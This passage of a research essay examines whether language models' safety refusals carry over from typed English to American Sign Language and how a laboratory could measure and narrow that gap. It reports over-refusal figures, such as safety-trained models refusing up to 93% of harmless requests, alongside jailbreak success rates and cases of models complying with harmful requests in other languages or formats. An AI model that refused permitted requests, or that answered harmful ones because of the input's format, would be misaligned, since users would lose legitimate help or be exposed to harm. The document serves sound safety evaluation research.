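Tone may also be lost. If the avatar signs with a blank face, a comforting message may seem cold, and a hedged claim may seem more certain than intended. The filter would pass both because the words are harmless.

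### Independence or a poor substitute

Many Deaf people already find text chatbots useful. In late 2024, Huffman and colleagues surveyed 80 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the United States, most of whom communicated mainly in ASL, and interviewed 11. Of the 68 who had used text chatbots, 14.7% felt anxious every day about writing to hearing people without AI, compared with 5.9% when they used it. One participant used ChatGPT to reword messages to hearing relatives and felt closer to them as a result.

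Among the 68 users, 44.1% had difficulty asking a chatbot questions, while 8.8% found its answers hard to understand. Another 22.1% mentioned the limited support for sign language. Many participants wanted to sign their questions and get answers in ASL. The figures suggest that signed input would help more people than a signing avatar would. But the researchers recruited partly through a university, and people who struggle more with English might need both.

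Atwell and colleagues surveyed 42 people on five continents, of whom 21 were Deaf, 12 were hard of hearing and 9 were hearing. More than 80% of the Deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents expected sign language technology to make more services available. Their reasons were often practical. Interpreters can be expensive or impossible to find, and one respondent said the technology provides "independence, autonomy, and critical support" when no interpreter is available.

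The same respondents also had worries. Among those who were Deaf, 81% were concerned about hearing people making money from the technology, 71% about how few deaf people lead or contribute to it, and 52% about how well it works. When the researchers asked whether anyone should develop it at all, 62% of Deaf respondents said yes and 5% said no. The remaining third gave their own answers, often saying it depended on Deaf people being involved. None of the hearing respondents gave their own answer, and 89% said yes.

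The survey had 21 Deaf respondents, so each accounts for almost five percentage points and the figures can't represent Deaf people worldwide. The questionnaire was in written languages, which may have put off people who prefer to sign, and the four researchers acknowledge that they are all hearing. The worries are still specific enough to take seriously. One respondent feared that hearing people would become less willing to provide for Deaf people, thinking "there's an app for that".

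Something similar has already happened with video interpreting. One respondent valued it because a doctor's office could offer it without the wait for an in-person interpreter. Another said hospitals' use of it had reduced access for friends, including one with cancer who had to try to follow an interpreter on a screen while in extreme pain.

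## How could the gap be measured?

A laboratory could give a model the same requests in text and in sign language, and compare how often it refuses each version. The comparison is fair only if both versions mean the same thing and the model understands both. Meeting those two conditions takes most of the work.

### Five forms of one request

Suppose one request asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house while the neighbour is away. The laboratory would prepare it in five forms:

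- the original English text
- a video of someone signing it in ASL
- the pose landmarks from that video
- a human translation of the video into English, by someone who hasn't seen the original text
- a machine transcript of the video, from a translator such as SL2T

The laboratory would give the model each form in a new conversation, with the same neutral instruction to answer the request. It would then compare refusal rates between each pair of forms.

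| Forms compared | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Original text and human translation | changes in meaning or wording when people translate into ASL and back |
| Human translation and signed video | the effect of signing itself, on the direct route |
| Human translation and machine transcript | the effect of machine errors, on the translation route |
| Signed video and pose landmarks | the effect of the signer's appearance and surroundings, plus errors in finding the landmarks |
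| Machine transcript and signed video | the difference between the two routes |

Comparing the human translation with the signed video is the best test of whether safety training carries over, because a comparison between the original text and the video would also reflect anything the signer added or left out.

Most general models can't take in landmarks as coordinates, so the laboratory might have to draw them as a moving stick figure. Because a stick figure is an unusual picture, it could itself affect the model's response. The landmark results will be easiest to interpret for a model that learned signing from landmarks.

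The test also needs a control for the presence of a video, since Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that even a blank image changed how readily many models refused. The laboratory could pair the typed human translation with a clip of the signer sitting still. If refusals fall as much with this clip as with the signed request, the signing didn't cause the fall.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends testing the model and the finished product separately (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A chatbot might, for example, refuse a machine transcript only because a text filter caught it.

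### What counts as the same request?

The logic of matching comes from Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025). *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* calls two inputs semantically equivalent if they have the same core meaning and are equally harmful. A model is "link-safe" on a set of such pairs if a safe response to one input in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. A single pair with one safe and one unsafe response shows that the model isn't link-safe.

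One study used linked datasets in which the same instruction appears as one message or several, as text or images, and in English, Welsh or Tamil. Averages over these datasets could hide attacks that work in only one format. Across all models, text attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% when spread over several. But of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only as a single message. A laboratory should therefore compare text and signing request by request as well as on average.

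Broomfield and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence that inputs are equivalent. One is a clearly specified transformation that preserves meaning, such as turning text into an image. The other is a high similarity score from a program that compares the meanings of sentences. Neither kind works well for ASL, because translators make choices that no fixed rule specifies, and no established program compares signed sentences with written ones.

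Scoring the human translation against the original text wouldn't show that the two versions match either. In *FLEURS-ASL*, Tanzer (2025) reports that a native Deaf signer scored 64.6 BLEURT when translating 40 of the benchmark's signed sentences back into English. The sample was small and the signer saw each sentence without its context, but Tanzer judged the translations to be good, and they still scored lower than the 70 that SL2T later reached on the full benchmark.

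People have to judge whether a signed request means the same as the written one. One Deaf translator could sign the request, a second could translate it back into English without seeing the original, and a third could compare both English versions with the video. The third would check whether they match on who does what to whom, what is negated, whether the request is a question, and how much detail it gives. ASL can show the shape or path of something that English only names, so a signed request could be more specific than the text, and perhaps more harmful.

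Some requests will fail this check and need to be recorded again. Pan and colleagues had a similar problem when they used software to turn harmful phrases into pictures and videos. Two models checked whether each result still matched its phrase, and only 80.6% of the pictures and 73.5% of the videos passed both checks the first time. The most common fault was missing objects.

Bad translations can also show up in the results. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to the MultiJail prompts from 61 model configurations (16 models, most of them run at several settings). They adapted a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question:

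P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is how safe the model is in general, and δ adjusts that for the language. The term β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

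Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but some of the most extreme values came from severe mistranslations. An extreme τ for a signed request would also be a good reason to rewatch the video. However, the method needs results from many models, and few models understand signing yet.

The same study found that 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 versions of Grok, were least safe in English. A test of signing should therefore allow for a gap in either direction.

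### A harmless twin for every harmful request

Each harmful request needs a harmless one with similar wording. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate sound and video, rewrites each harmful item to remove the harm but keep the people, objects and setting. The request about the neighbour's house could be paired with one about getting into one's own house after losing the key.

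If a model refuses both a harmful request and its harmless twin, its refusals are not evidence that it can detect harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, refused 69% of the harmless requests that Broomfield and colleagues presented in unusual image formats.

Twins in ASL can differ in ways that are hard for a model to detect. A flat hand directed at the signer's chest means "my", and the same hand directed at a spot to the side can mean "the neighbour's". Other twins might differ in a fingerspelled name or a head shake. The laboratory should record which kind of difference each pair has. If a model treats twins alike only when the difference is a head shake, it is probably failing to detect it.

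The test requests should be newly written. The Frontier Model Forum warns that most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, which may have been in models' training data. A model might refuse a well-known AdvBench prompt in text partly because that prompt was in its training data. This wouldn't help it refuse the signed version, so the gap would look larger than it is.

Some test requests should also be composed in ASL. Translations of English tests can miss harms that have no English counterpart, so the forum recommends prompts that native users write. A Deaf contributor might think of a scam aimed at people who use video relay interpreters, which hearing test designers could easily overlook.

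### Recording the requests

Tanzer's work on FLEURS-ASL shows what good recordings involve. Five Certified Deaf Interpreters made the translations. These interpreters are Deaf or hard-of-hearing professionals with native or near-native fluency. Not all of them have experience translating from written English, so Tanzer chose ones who did. Each candidate was first paid to translate a sample article. The interpreters spent five to six hours preparing for every hour of finished video.

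Correcting a signed translation is much harder than correcting a written one, because fixing a mistake in a long passage can mean recording the whole passage again, which may introduce new mistakes. This should be less of a problem for a refusal test, since most harmful requests are only a sentence or two.

In *ASL and AI tools*, linguists at Gallaudet University, which serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students, advise developers against the common practice of building ASL datasets from people who are still learning the language or from interpreters who read out prepared sentences. Their advice is about training data, but the risk is similar in a test. Bragg and colleagues point out that signers reading from a script may borrow the structure of the written sentence. Such signing could be easier for a model than everyday ASL because it is closer to English. Signers should therefore study each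 request in advance and sign it without the text in front of them.

A refusal test should include more than one signer, because signing varies widely between people. The median sentence in FLEURS-ASL took 10.3 seconds for the fastest signer and 22.7 seconds for the slowest. Four of the five signers were right-handed, and Tanzer acknowledges limited variation in age and skin tone. The test should also include regional and community varieties such as Philadelphia ASL and Black ASL.

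If each signer records different requests, a laboratory can't tell whether a low refusal rate comes from the signer or the requests. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* avoided this problem by using one synthetic voice for all its safety prompts and varying the voice only in a separate fairness test. In a signing test, every signer could record the same core set of requests, with the remaining requests divided among them. Comparing refusal rates across signers on the core set would show how much the signer affects the results.

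### Protecting the signers

A signer has to appear on camera asking for help with a crime, and their face must be visible because it carries part of the grammar. Out of context, the clip could make the request look sincere. Deaf communities are often small, and a Certified Deaf Interpreter may work in courts and hospitals, where such a clip could do serious damage.

The interpreters for FLEURS-ASL gave informed consent to the use of their videos in machine learning, and Tanzer published the videos without blurring. That was reasonable for translated encyclopedia articles, but videos of harmful requests need narrower consent. Signers should be able to withdraw, and they should know who will be able to watch the videos, how long the laboratory will keep them, and whether anyone may use them to train a model or generate new signing. Bragg and colleagues also ask who owns signed data, since the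 signers, the institution that collects it and the wider Deaf community may each have a claim. A laboratory should settle this before recording begins.

The material can also be upsetting. Someone translating a threat into Swahili only has to type it, but a signer has to perform it with their face and body, perhaps several times. Signers should see the topics beforehand and be free to skip any of them without losing pay. The laboratory could also limit how many disturbing requests a person records in a day and offer counselling in ASL. Graders need the same protection, because they read whatever the model produces. The recordings should exclude some topics entirely, such as the sexual abuse of children.

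Releasing the test videos publicly would reveal who the signers are and let developers train on the test. The laboratory could instead keep the videos on a secure server, run other groups' models there, and publish only the methods and overall results. Releasing landmarks alone would protect signers better than releasing video, but people who know a signer might still recognise the signer's movements.

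The Frontier Model Forum warns that sensitive test items can also leak through translators, translation software and annotation platforms. The machine transcripts carry this risk because a laboratory outside Google that used SL2T through a phone would send Google the landmarks for every request. It would need either an agreement with Google or its own translator. Choosing requests that are plainly harmful but contain no dangerous technical detail would also limit the damage from any leak.

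### Checking what the model understood

Pan and colleagues also gave each model a harmless instruction to describe what it perceived. Five language models compared the description with the original request and voted on whether the tested model had understood it. People reviewed any three-to-two vote.

For signing, the laboratory could ask the model, "What is this person asking for?" Fluent signers should compare the answer with the video, using a list of details fixed in advance by the laboratory. A description that includes the locked house but not whose house it is shouldn't count as understanding. If the model refuses to describe the video, the laboratory should record that separately, because the model may have recognised the harm or may tend to refuse videos of people.

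Without this check, a model that can't read the requests could look safe. Broomfield and colleagues found that models properly understood 44.82% of harmful instructions in Welsh or Tamil as text, but only 2.83% as images. The average attack success rate for the images was correspondingly low. But GPT-4o didn't fit these averages. It gave at least partly harmful answers to 86% of the Welsh requests shown as a single image, which it could hardly have done without reading them. The check therefore has to cover each request with each model.

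A correct description still doesn't prove that the model uses its understanding when it answers. Bin Safi's work on Arabizi showed that models could often pick out the meaning of a request but then wrote about something else, and Zhang, Fu and colleagues found recognition without refusal in video. If a model gives a relevant answer to a harmless twin, such as the signed question about a lost key, it can evidently use that kind of signing in an answer. The strictest rule would count a harmful request as understood only if the model described it correctly and answered its twin sensibly. If the model refused the twin, the description alone would have to be enough.

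Any such rule favours easier requests, such as those without fingerspelled chemical names, so the laboratory should also report the rates for all requests. These show what happens to people who sign, while the rates for understood requests show whether refusal carries over.

### Grading the answers

Labeling each response only as "refused" or "complied" hides whether the answer was harmful. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* used four labels: a refusal, a harmless answer, a risky answer with warnings, and a plainly harmful answer. Among the spoken requests it understood, Phi-4 refused about 50%, gave harmless answers to about 40%, and gave risky or harmful answers to about 10%. Counting everything except a refusal as harmful would have raised that last figure to about 50%, five times too high. A signing test should add a fifth label for answers to a request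 the signer didn't make.

Language models now do most grading of this kind, but they make more mistakes in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of two open models in ten languages, run by government institutes from several countries. In six of the languages, the judge model disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of the answers, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The disagreements were most commonly over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, which the judge often accepted because of the warning.

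Few researchers have studied the problem closely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges. Only 33 used them to assess answers in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of these used only one judge model.

One advantage of a signing test is that the model normally answers in English, where automatic judges are most reliable. But the judge also needs the request, and if it receives the original English text, it may miss places where the signing differs from that text. Fluent signers should therefore watch the videos and grade at least a random sample of the answers, plus every answer the model signs. They should not be told which form of the request produced each answer.

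The laboratory then has to compare the judge with these graders. Simple agreement can be misleading when most answers are refusals, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 90% of answers and each labels 85% as refusals. They would agree on 74.5% by chance (0.85² + 0.15²), so κ is only 0.61. Zhang, Patel and colleagues reported a κ of 0.80 to 0.83 between their judge and two human graders. That is a good result, although the human graders were two of the researchers and relied on Google Translate for most languages.

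Researchers need to validate the judge separately for each form of the request. If it mistook 10% of refusals for harmful answers after signed requests, but none after typed ones, this error alone could create a gap of almost 10 percentage points. Tests in which a chatbot carries out tasks need even more human grading. The UK AI Security Institute reported that judge models frequently disagreed with human annotators in multilingual tests of AI agents.

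### How many requests would it take?

An invented example shows the scale. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests as text (using the human translations) and 85% as signing, counting only requests that it understood in both forms. For every 100 pairs, the results could look like this:

| | Signing refused | Signing not refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text refused | 83 | 12 | 95 |
| Text not refused | 2 | 3 | 5 |
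| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

In 86 pairs the outcome is the same for both forms, so these pairs don't help to show which form the model refuses more often. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 14. If b is the number of pairs in which the model refuses only the text, and c is the number in which it refuses only the signing, the test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

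Here the statistic is (12 − 2)² / 14 = 7.1. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if refusal were equally likely in both forms, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The laboratory has to choose the number of pairs before it knows the results. A common goal is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is as large as expected. Let p be the expected share of pairs in which the model refuses only the text, and q the share in which it refuses only the signing. The number of understood pairs needed is:

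n = [1.96√(p + q) + 0.84√(p + q − (p − q)²)]² / (p − q)²

With p = 0.12 and q = 0.02:

n = [1.96√0.14 + 0.84√0.13]² / 0.10² ≈ 107.4

That rounds up to 108. If the model understands 60% of the signed requests, the laboratory has to record 108 / 0.60 = 180 harmful requests in sign. Without matching, it would need about 140 understood requests in text and another 140 in sign.

Recording a matching harmless request for each harmful one brings the total to 360 videos. If each lasts 13.3 seconds, the median sentence length in FLEURS-ASL, the finished videos would run about 80 minutes and require seven or eight hours of preparation for one signer. Recruiting, checking, re-recording and grading would take much longer, but the project would still be small for a large AI company.

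Smaller gaps take many more recordings to detect. If the model refused only the text in 9% of pairs and only the signing in 4%, the gap would be 5 points instead of 10. The laboratory would need 406 understood pairs, which would take about 680 recordings of harmful requests. It would also need a full-sized sample for each dialect in which it wanted to detect a gap reliably.

Three signers who record the same request don't provide three independent pairs, because a request that is hard for the model will often be hard whoever signs it. Repeated answers to one video don't count as extra pairs either, but they are still worth collecting because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Zhang, Patel and colleagues ran every prompt ten times and found that answers varied more in low-resource languages. The laboratory could also run each prompt ten times and count a request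 as refused if the model refuses it more than half the time.

### Measurements inside the model

If a model describes a signed request correctly but doesn't refuse it, its activations may help explain why. Researchers would compute a refusal direction from typed requests, then measure how far each signed request moves the activations along it. A developer can do this with any of its own models, but outsiders need models whose internals are open.

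The raw measurement is unreliable because a picture can move the activations whatever it shows. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the text refusal direction with the shift caused by adding a harmless image. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.35 over 15 test conditions and was above zero in all of them. To remove this effect, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* subtracts the average activation for randomly coloured images. It then measures how well the direction separates harmful inputs from harmless ones:

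separation = mean cos(h − μ, r̂) for harmful inputs − mean cos(h − μ, r̂) for harmless inputs

Here h is the activation for one input, μ is the average activation for the coloured images and r̂ is the refusal direction. For signed inputs, clips of people signing ordinary statements would work better than coloured images, because they would also remove the effect of seeing a person sign.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that a picture can't answer, repeats its measurements with random directions and with directions computed after shuffling the labels. These controls would be useful here because if a random direction separated signed requests as well as the refusal direction did, the refusal direction's result would mean nothing. The laboratory should also use separate data to choose which layers to measure, as Zhang, Fu and colleagues did for video. Otherwise,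 it could search through dozens of layers until one gave the expected result by chance.

Low separation would suggest that the model doesn't recognise the harm in signed requests, even if it can describe them. High separation with few refusals would suggest that it recognises the harm but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal, as Aziz and colleagues found in several written languages. The laboratory could test this by strengthening the refusal direction while the model processes signing. If the model then refused the harmful requests but still answered their harmless twins, this would suggest that the refusal mechanism it learned from text also works for signing.

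### Which results would support each hypothesis?

Mismatched generalisation predicts that a model will refuse fewer signed requests than typed ones even when it understands both. The strongest support would come from testing several models with different levels of skill in ASL and finding that the better ones understood far more requests but refused no larger a share of those they understood.

If refusal attaches to meaning, a model should refuse the harmful requests it understands almost as often in sign language as in English. Its internal representations should also clearly separate harmful signed requests from their harmless twins, and deleting the English refusal direction should stop it from refusing signed requests. These results would be convincing evidence only if the model's safety training included no signed data, which its developer can check but outsiders usually can't.

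If the gap were wide in models that barely understand signing and narrow in models that understand it well, the results would fit the hypothesis that a model needs more understanding to recognise harm than to attempt an answer. Fewer refusals of both harmful and harmless signed requests would suggest that the model is less cautious with signed requests in general. If the machine transcripts led to fewer refusals but the signed videos didn't, the translation would be the cause.

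Failing to find a significant gap doesn't show that there isn't one. Suppose the model refuses only the text in 5% of pairs and only the signing in another 5%. The measured gap is zero, but with 108 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so the model could still be refusing 6 fewer signed requests than text requests in every 100. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 430 understood pairs, so good evidence that refusal carries over would need about four times as many recordings as evidence of a 10-point gap.

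## What would narrow the gap?

If such a test found a gap, a developer could translate the signing into text, train the model to refuse harmful requests without using signed data, train it on real signed requests, or filter its input and output. The options that need the fewest resources reuse English safety training, so they depend on how closely the system connects signing to English. Most of the four options can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, and few studies have measured this effect properly.

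### Translating before answering

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) tried this with pictures. A multimodal model first describes the picture with the user's question in mind, then answers from the description alone:

answer = LM(no image, description + question)

Anything harmful in the picture now reaches the model as words, which its safety training covers. The second prompt also tells the model to be harmless and ethical, so the switch to words may not account for all of the improvement. Pairing SL2T with a chatbot works in much the same way, since the signing reaches the chatbot as text.

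The translation has to keep whatever makes a request dangerous or harmless. Software can usually preserve this in plainly worded text. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* used AI models to translate 296 harmful English requests into several lower-resource languages. A separate model judged that 93.6% to 100% of the translations kept the harmful intent, depending on the language. Subtler material is harder to translate. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that machine translation removed context that models of every size needed to recognise hateful memes. A signed insult that depends on the signer's expression could lose its meaning in the same way.

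Developers could train a translator to keep the details that matter for safety. *SafeCap* (2026) does this for image captions. One model answers a question while looking at the image, and another answers after reading only the caption. A judge gives the caption a score of 1 if both answers recognise a risk, or if neither does and neither contains unsafe advice. Any other result scores 0, which penalises captions that hide a danger or invent one.

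A chatbot could respond to both a machine translation and a human translation of the same signed video, and the judge could compare the two answers. The machine translator would lose a point whenever a missing "not" changed whether the answer was safe, even if it barely changed the BLEURT score. Nobody seems to have tried this with a sign language.

Only inaccurate translations, such as those that drop a "not", should cause extra refusals. Signers who read English comfortably could catch some of these errors if the app showed them the text before sending it. Translation also requires a second model and adds a short delay.

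### More safety training in text

On the direct route, the cheapest remedy is more text-only safety training, in the hope that it carries over. Preference training in English made models less toxic in many other languages, but the evidence for images is mixed. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* connected an image encoder to a language model that had already been through thorough safety training, and found that the model's safety on text didn't carry over well to images.

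Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, got much better results by training the language model after it already had an encoder. Their method, unlearning, pushes a model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals. Training minimises:

loss = −0.5 × L_harm + L_refuse + L_normal

L_harm is small when the model assigns high probability to a harmful answer, so training with the minus sign makes such answers less likely. L_refuse is small when the model assigns high probability to a refusal. L_normal measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have moved from the original model's.

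They compared this with training on images and text together. These are the percentage success rates against LLaVA-1.5 for two sets of attacks that combine images and text, along with the training time.

| Training | First attack set | Second attack set | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, small image set | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
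| Example refusals, small image set | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Example refusals, varied image set | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that training on images has no added benefit, but the small image set contained only one kind of attack, harmful text inside an image. With a varied set, even ordinary training on refusals came close to text-only unlearning. The comparison mostly shows that variety matters, and it doesn't include unlearning on the varied images.

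*SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites a later finding by Hu and colleagues that text-only safety training helped only when the typed part of the request was explicitly harmful. When the harm was only in the picture, training on pairs of images and text worked better. This finding is more worrying for signing because a signed request may have no typed part at all.

Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test whether LLaVA-1.5 started refusing harmless requests that sound risky (over-refusal). The model stayed equally accurate on questions about pictures, but an automatic judge of human preference rated its answers to ordinary text questions lower (0.31, down from 0.49).

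### Embeddings in place of pictures

SEA tries to get the benefit of multimodal safety data without collecting any. It creates embeddings, the vectors that an encoder would normally compute from a picture, without using a picture. For a typed request about how to get into a neighbour's locked house, the process would go roughly like this:

1. GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrase and replaces it with "this activity". It also turns the phrase into a sentence, such as "A person breaks into a house."
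2. The encoder processes a blank image to produce a starting embedding.
3. The researchers freeze the model and adjust the embedding until the model describes the "image" with that sentence. They also make it name a randomly chosen visual style, which adds variety.
4. They pair the embedding with the reworded request and the original safe answer, then train the language model on these pairs.

In step 3, the researchers look for the embedding E that minimises:

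loss = −½ [log p(a₁ | q₁, E) + log p(a₂ | q₂, E)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the questions about content and style, and a₁ and a₂ are the answers the researchers want. For video and audio, they start with a blank video or silence.

Lu and colleagues used 3,000 text examples, 1,000 of them harmless. They tried two kinds of training: imitating example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. The results below are average percentage attack success rates over text-only and multimodal attacks.

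| Input | Before | Examples, text only | Examples, SEA | DPO, text only | DPO, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (LLaVA-1.5) | 41.7 | 13.3 | 1.9 | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| Video (Qwen2-VL-7B) | 52.7 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| Audio (Qwen2-Audio) | 20.2 | 11.9 | 2.3 | 16.4 | 4.9 |

SEA beat text-only training in every comparison. The size of the improvement for video is uncertain, because the same untrained model averages only 34.5% in another of the paper's tables. The method also needs little compute. A video embedding took about 20 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, so 3,000 would take about 17 hours.

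Training on example answers lowered the image model's score on MME, a broad test of picture understanding, from 1,486 to 1,114, while DPO lowered it only to 1,463. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether any of the models began to refuse harmless requests more often.

### Could SEA work for signing?

SEA's embeddings represent a scene or an object, and its questions are about what the input shows. For signing, researchers would have to ask the model "What is this person asking for?" and adjust the embedding until the model replied with the right English request.

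But a model that can read printed text might give that reply to an embedding that resembles a caption rather than signing. Training on such embeddings would teach it to refuse text in images, which recent models already do well in English. Researchers could instead start from a real clip of harmless signing and penalise the embedding for moving too far from it. They would then need real signed requests to test whether this worked.

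SEA's quality checks would also be too lenient for language. For activities, Lu and colleagues accepted an embedding if all but one word of the description matched, which allows for a different verb tense but would also allow a missing "not". When they reworded the question about content, the model gave the intended content for 97.2% of the audio embeddings but only 69.5% of the video ones.

SEA can teach a model to refuse only what it already understands, but other requests pose little danger anyway.

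The method in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* may suit signing better. It trains a model to produce similar activations at every layer for a picture and its caption, so that the mechanism for refusing harmful text also works on pictures. For signing, a developer could use ordinary videos captioned with English translations, and nobody would need to sign a harmful request. Inaccurate captions may weaken the effect, according to the paper, and the captions on signed web videos are often loose translations. A model trained this way might also learn to ignore whatever the captions leave out, such as a head shake.

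### Training on real videos

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVID*, built safety data from 12,377 real videos. Three models described each video, and GPT-4 merged the descriptions. Gemini then wrote questions meant to draw bad answers. A video model with weak safety training supplied the answer to avoid, and GPT-4 wrote a better one from the text description. This produced about 350,000 pairs of answers for DPO, which minimises:

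loss = −log σ(β [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

Here π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the chosen and rejected answers, and π₀ gives the same probabilities for the original model. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the original model. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

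LLaVA-NeXT-Video's share of safe answers rose from 54.0% to 96.4% on everyday harmful questions, and from 46.2% to 85.9% on versions that people had rewritten to hide the harm. It also became safer on text alone, with its score on one test rising from 74.7% to 94.0%.

Wang and colleagues report that the model stayed helpful, but they measured this on two sets of jailbreak questions, which are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests. Its average score for reasoning about videos fell slightly, from 1.14 to 0.99, while its perception score rose. Training used a cluster of 160 data-centre GPUs, so this method is much more expensive than SEA.

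The same approach could work for signing, with a human translation in place of the video description. A text model could write the safe answers from the translation, so people would only have to record and translate the requests. Wang and colleagues warn that their method depends on how faithful the descriptions are, and a human translation should be more faithful than a machine's description of a scene.

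However, Wang and colleagues could reuse each video for about 28 pairs because the questions were typed. A signed question is itself a video, so every new request needs a new recording. Smaller datasets can still help a lot. The method in the next part used 4,055 examples. The same number of signed requests, at 13.3 seconds each, would make about 15 hours of finished video. At the pace of the FLEURS-ASL interpreters, they would need 75 to 90 hours of preparation.

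Those recordings might not have to cover every kind of harm. Zhang, Patel and colleagues analysed the MultiJail prompts and found that models that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others too. They compared different models, and only on text, so this is weak evidence about how training on a few signed topics would generalise.

### The cost in refusals

*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured how often safety training makes multimodal models refuse harmless requests. The test inputs look risky but aren't, such as a picture of a basketball game with the word "Shoot!!" The table compares training methods for LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons before it answers.

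| Training | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 30.7 |
| VLGuard | 0.5 | 93.2 |
| MSR-Align | 11.7 | 59.6 |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8 | 71.7 |
| Self-guided | 1.7 | 55.9 |

Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align train a model on reasoning written by a stronger model. Yousaf and colleagues suspect that this also passes on the stronger model's refusal habits. In their self-guided method, the model writes its own training examples. For a harmful request, it reasons about the request, revises that reasoning with guidance on what the harm is, and then writes an answer with separate guidance on what to decide. For a harmless request, it answers as it normally would.

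The separate guidance for the decision was essential. With guidance on the reasoning alone, attacks still succeeded 29.9% of the time, because the model could identify the harm and still comply.

The self-guided method leads to fewer refusals of harmless requests than Think-in-Safety, but still to many. On one of the two sets of harmless requests, refusals rose from 16.3% to 54.3%. A second model, R1-OneVision, refused fewer harmless requests with the self-guided method than with Think-in-Safety (58.7% against 69.5%), but slightly more attacks succeeded (2.6% against 1.3%).

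Standard ability tests missed almost all of this over-refusal. Think-in-Safety lowered LLaVA-CoT's average score on general picture questions only from 61.5 to 61.1, but more than doubled its refusals of harmless requests. The ability scores for SEA and text-only unlearning are therefore poor evidence that those methods avoid over-refusal.

In the same study, telling LLaVA-CoT that the input was harmful and that it should refuse reduced attack success from 55.6% to zero when the harmful request was typed, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when it was in the image. The two conditions weren't identical, because the model uses its multimodal reasoning mode only when given an image. *V-DEAL*'s instruction to examine the video worked much better, but nobody tested it on harmless videos.

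For signing, the self-guided method would need a model that can already understand the requests. Researchers could show it the English translation while it writes its training examples, then remove the translation for training. Each harmful recording should be paired with a similar harmless one, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse signed requests in general.

### How well do filters work outside English?

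Filters can be added or replaced without changing the chatbot. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open filters that take a written policy and check whether a text breaks it. They accept only text. In an internal test, the larger filter matched the correct labels for every policy at once on 46.3% of the items, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5.

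The report includes results from a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, on which the larger filter scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that these results don't directly measure filtering. A filter that scores lower in Yoruba may well filter worse in it too, but other researchers had to test that.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) did so in ten African languages. It started from questions written by experts such as doctors, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote a policy for each question, other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the policy, and Google Translate translated everything. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for four filters.

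| Filter | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |

Most filters missed more violations in the African languages. Using a bigger filter didn't help, and neither did a long list of supported languages. Qwen3Guard, which is claimed to cover 119 languages, scored low in English and even lower in the African languages. It uses its own fixed rules rather than the test's policies, which probably explains the low English score but not the further drop.

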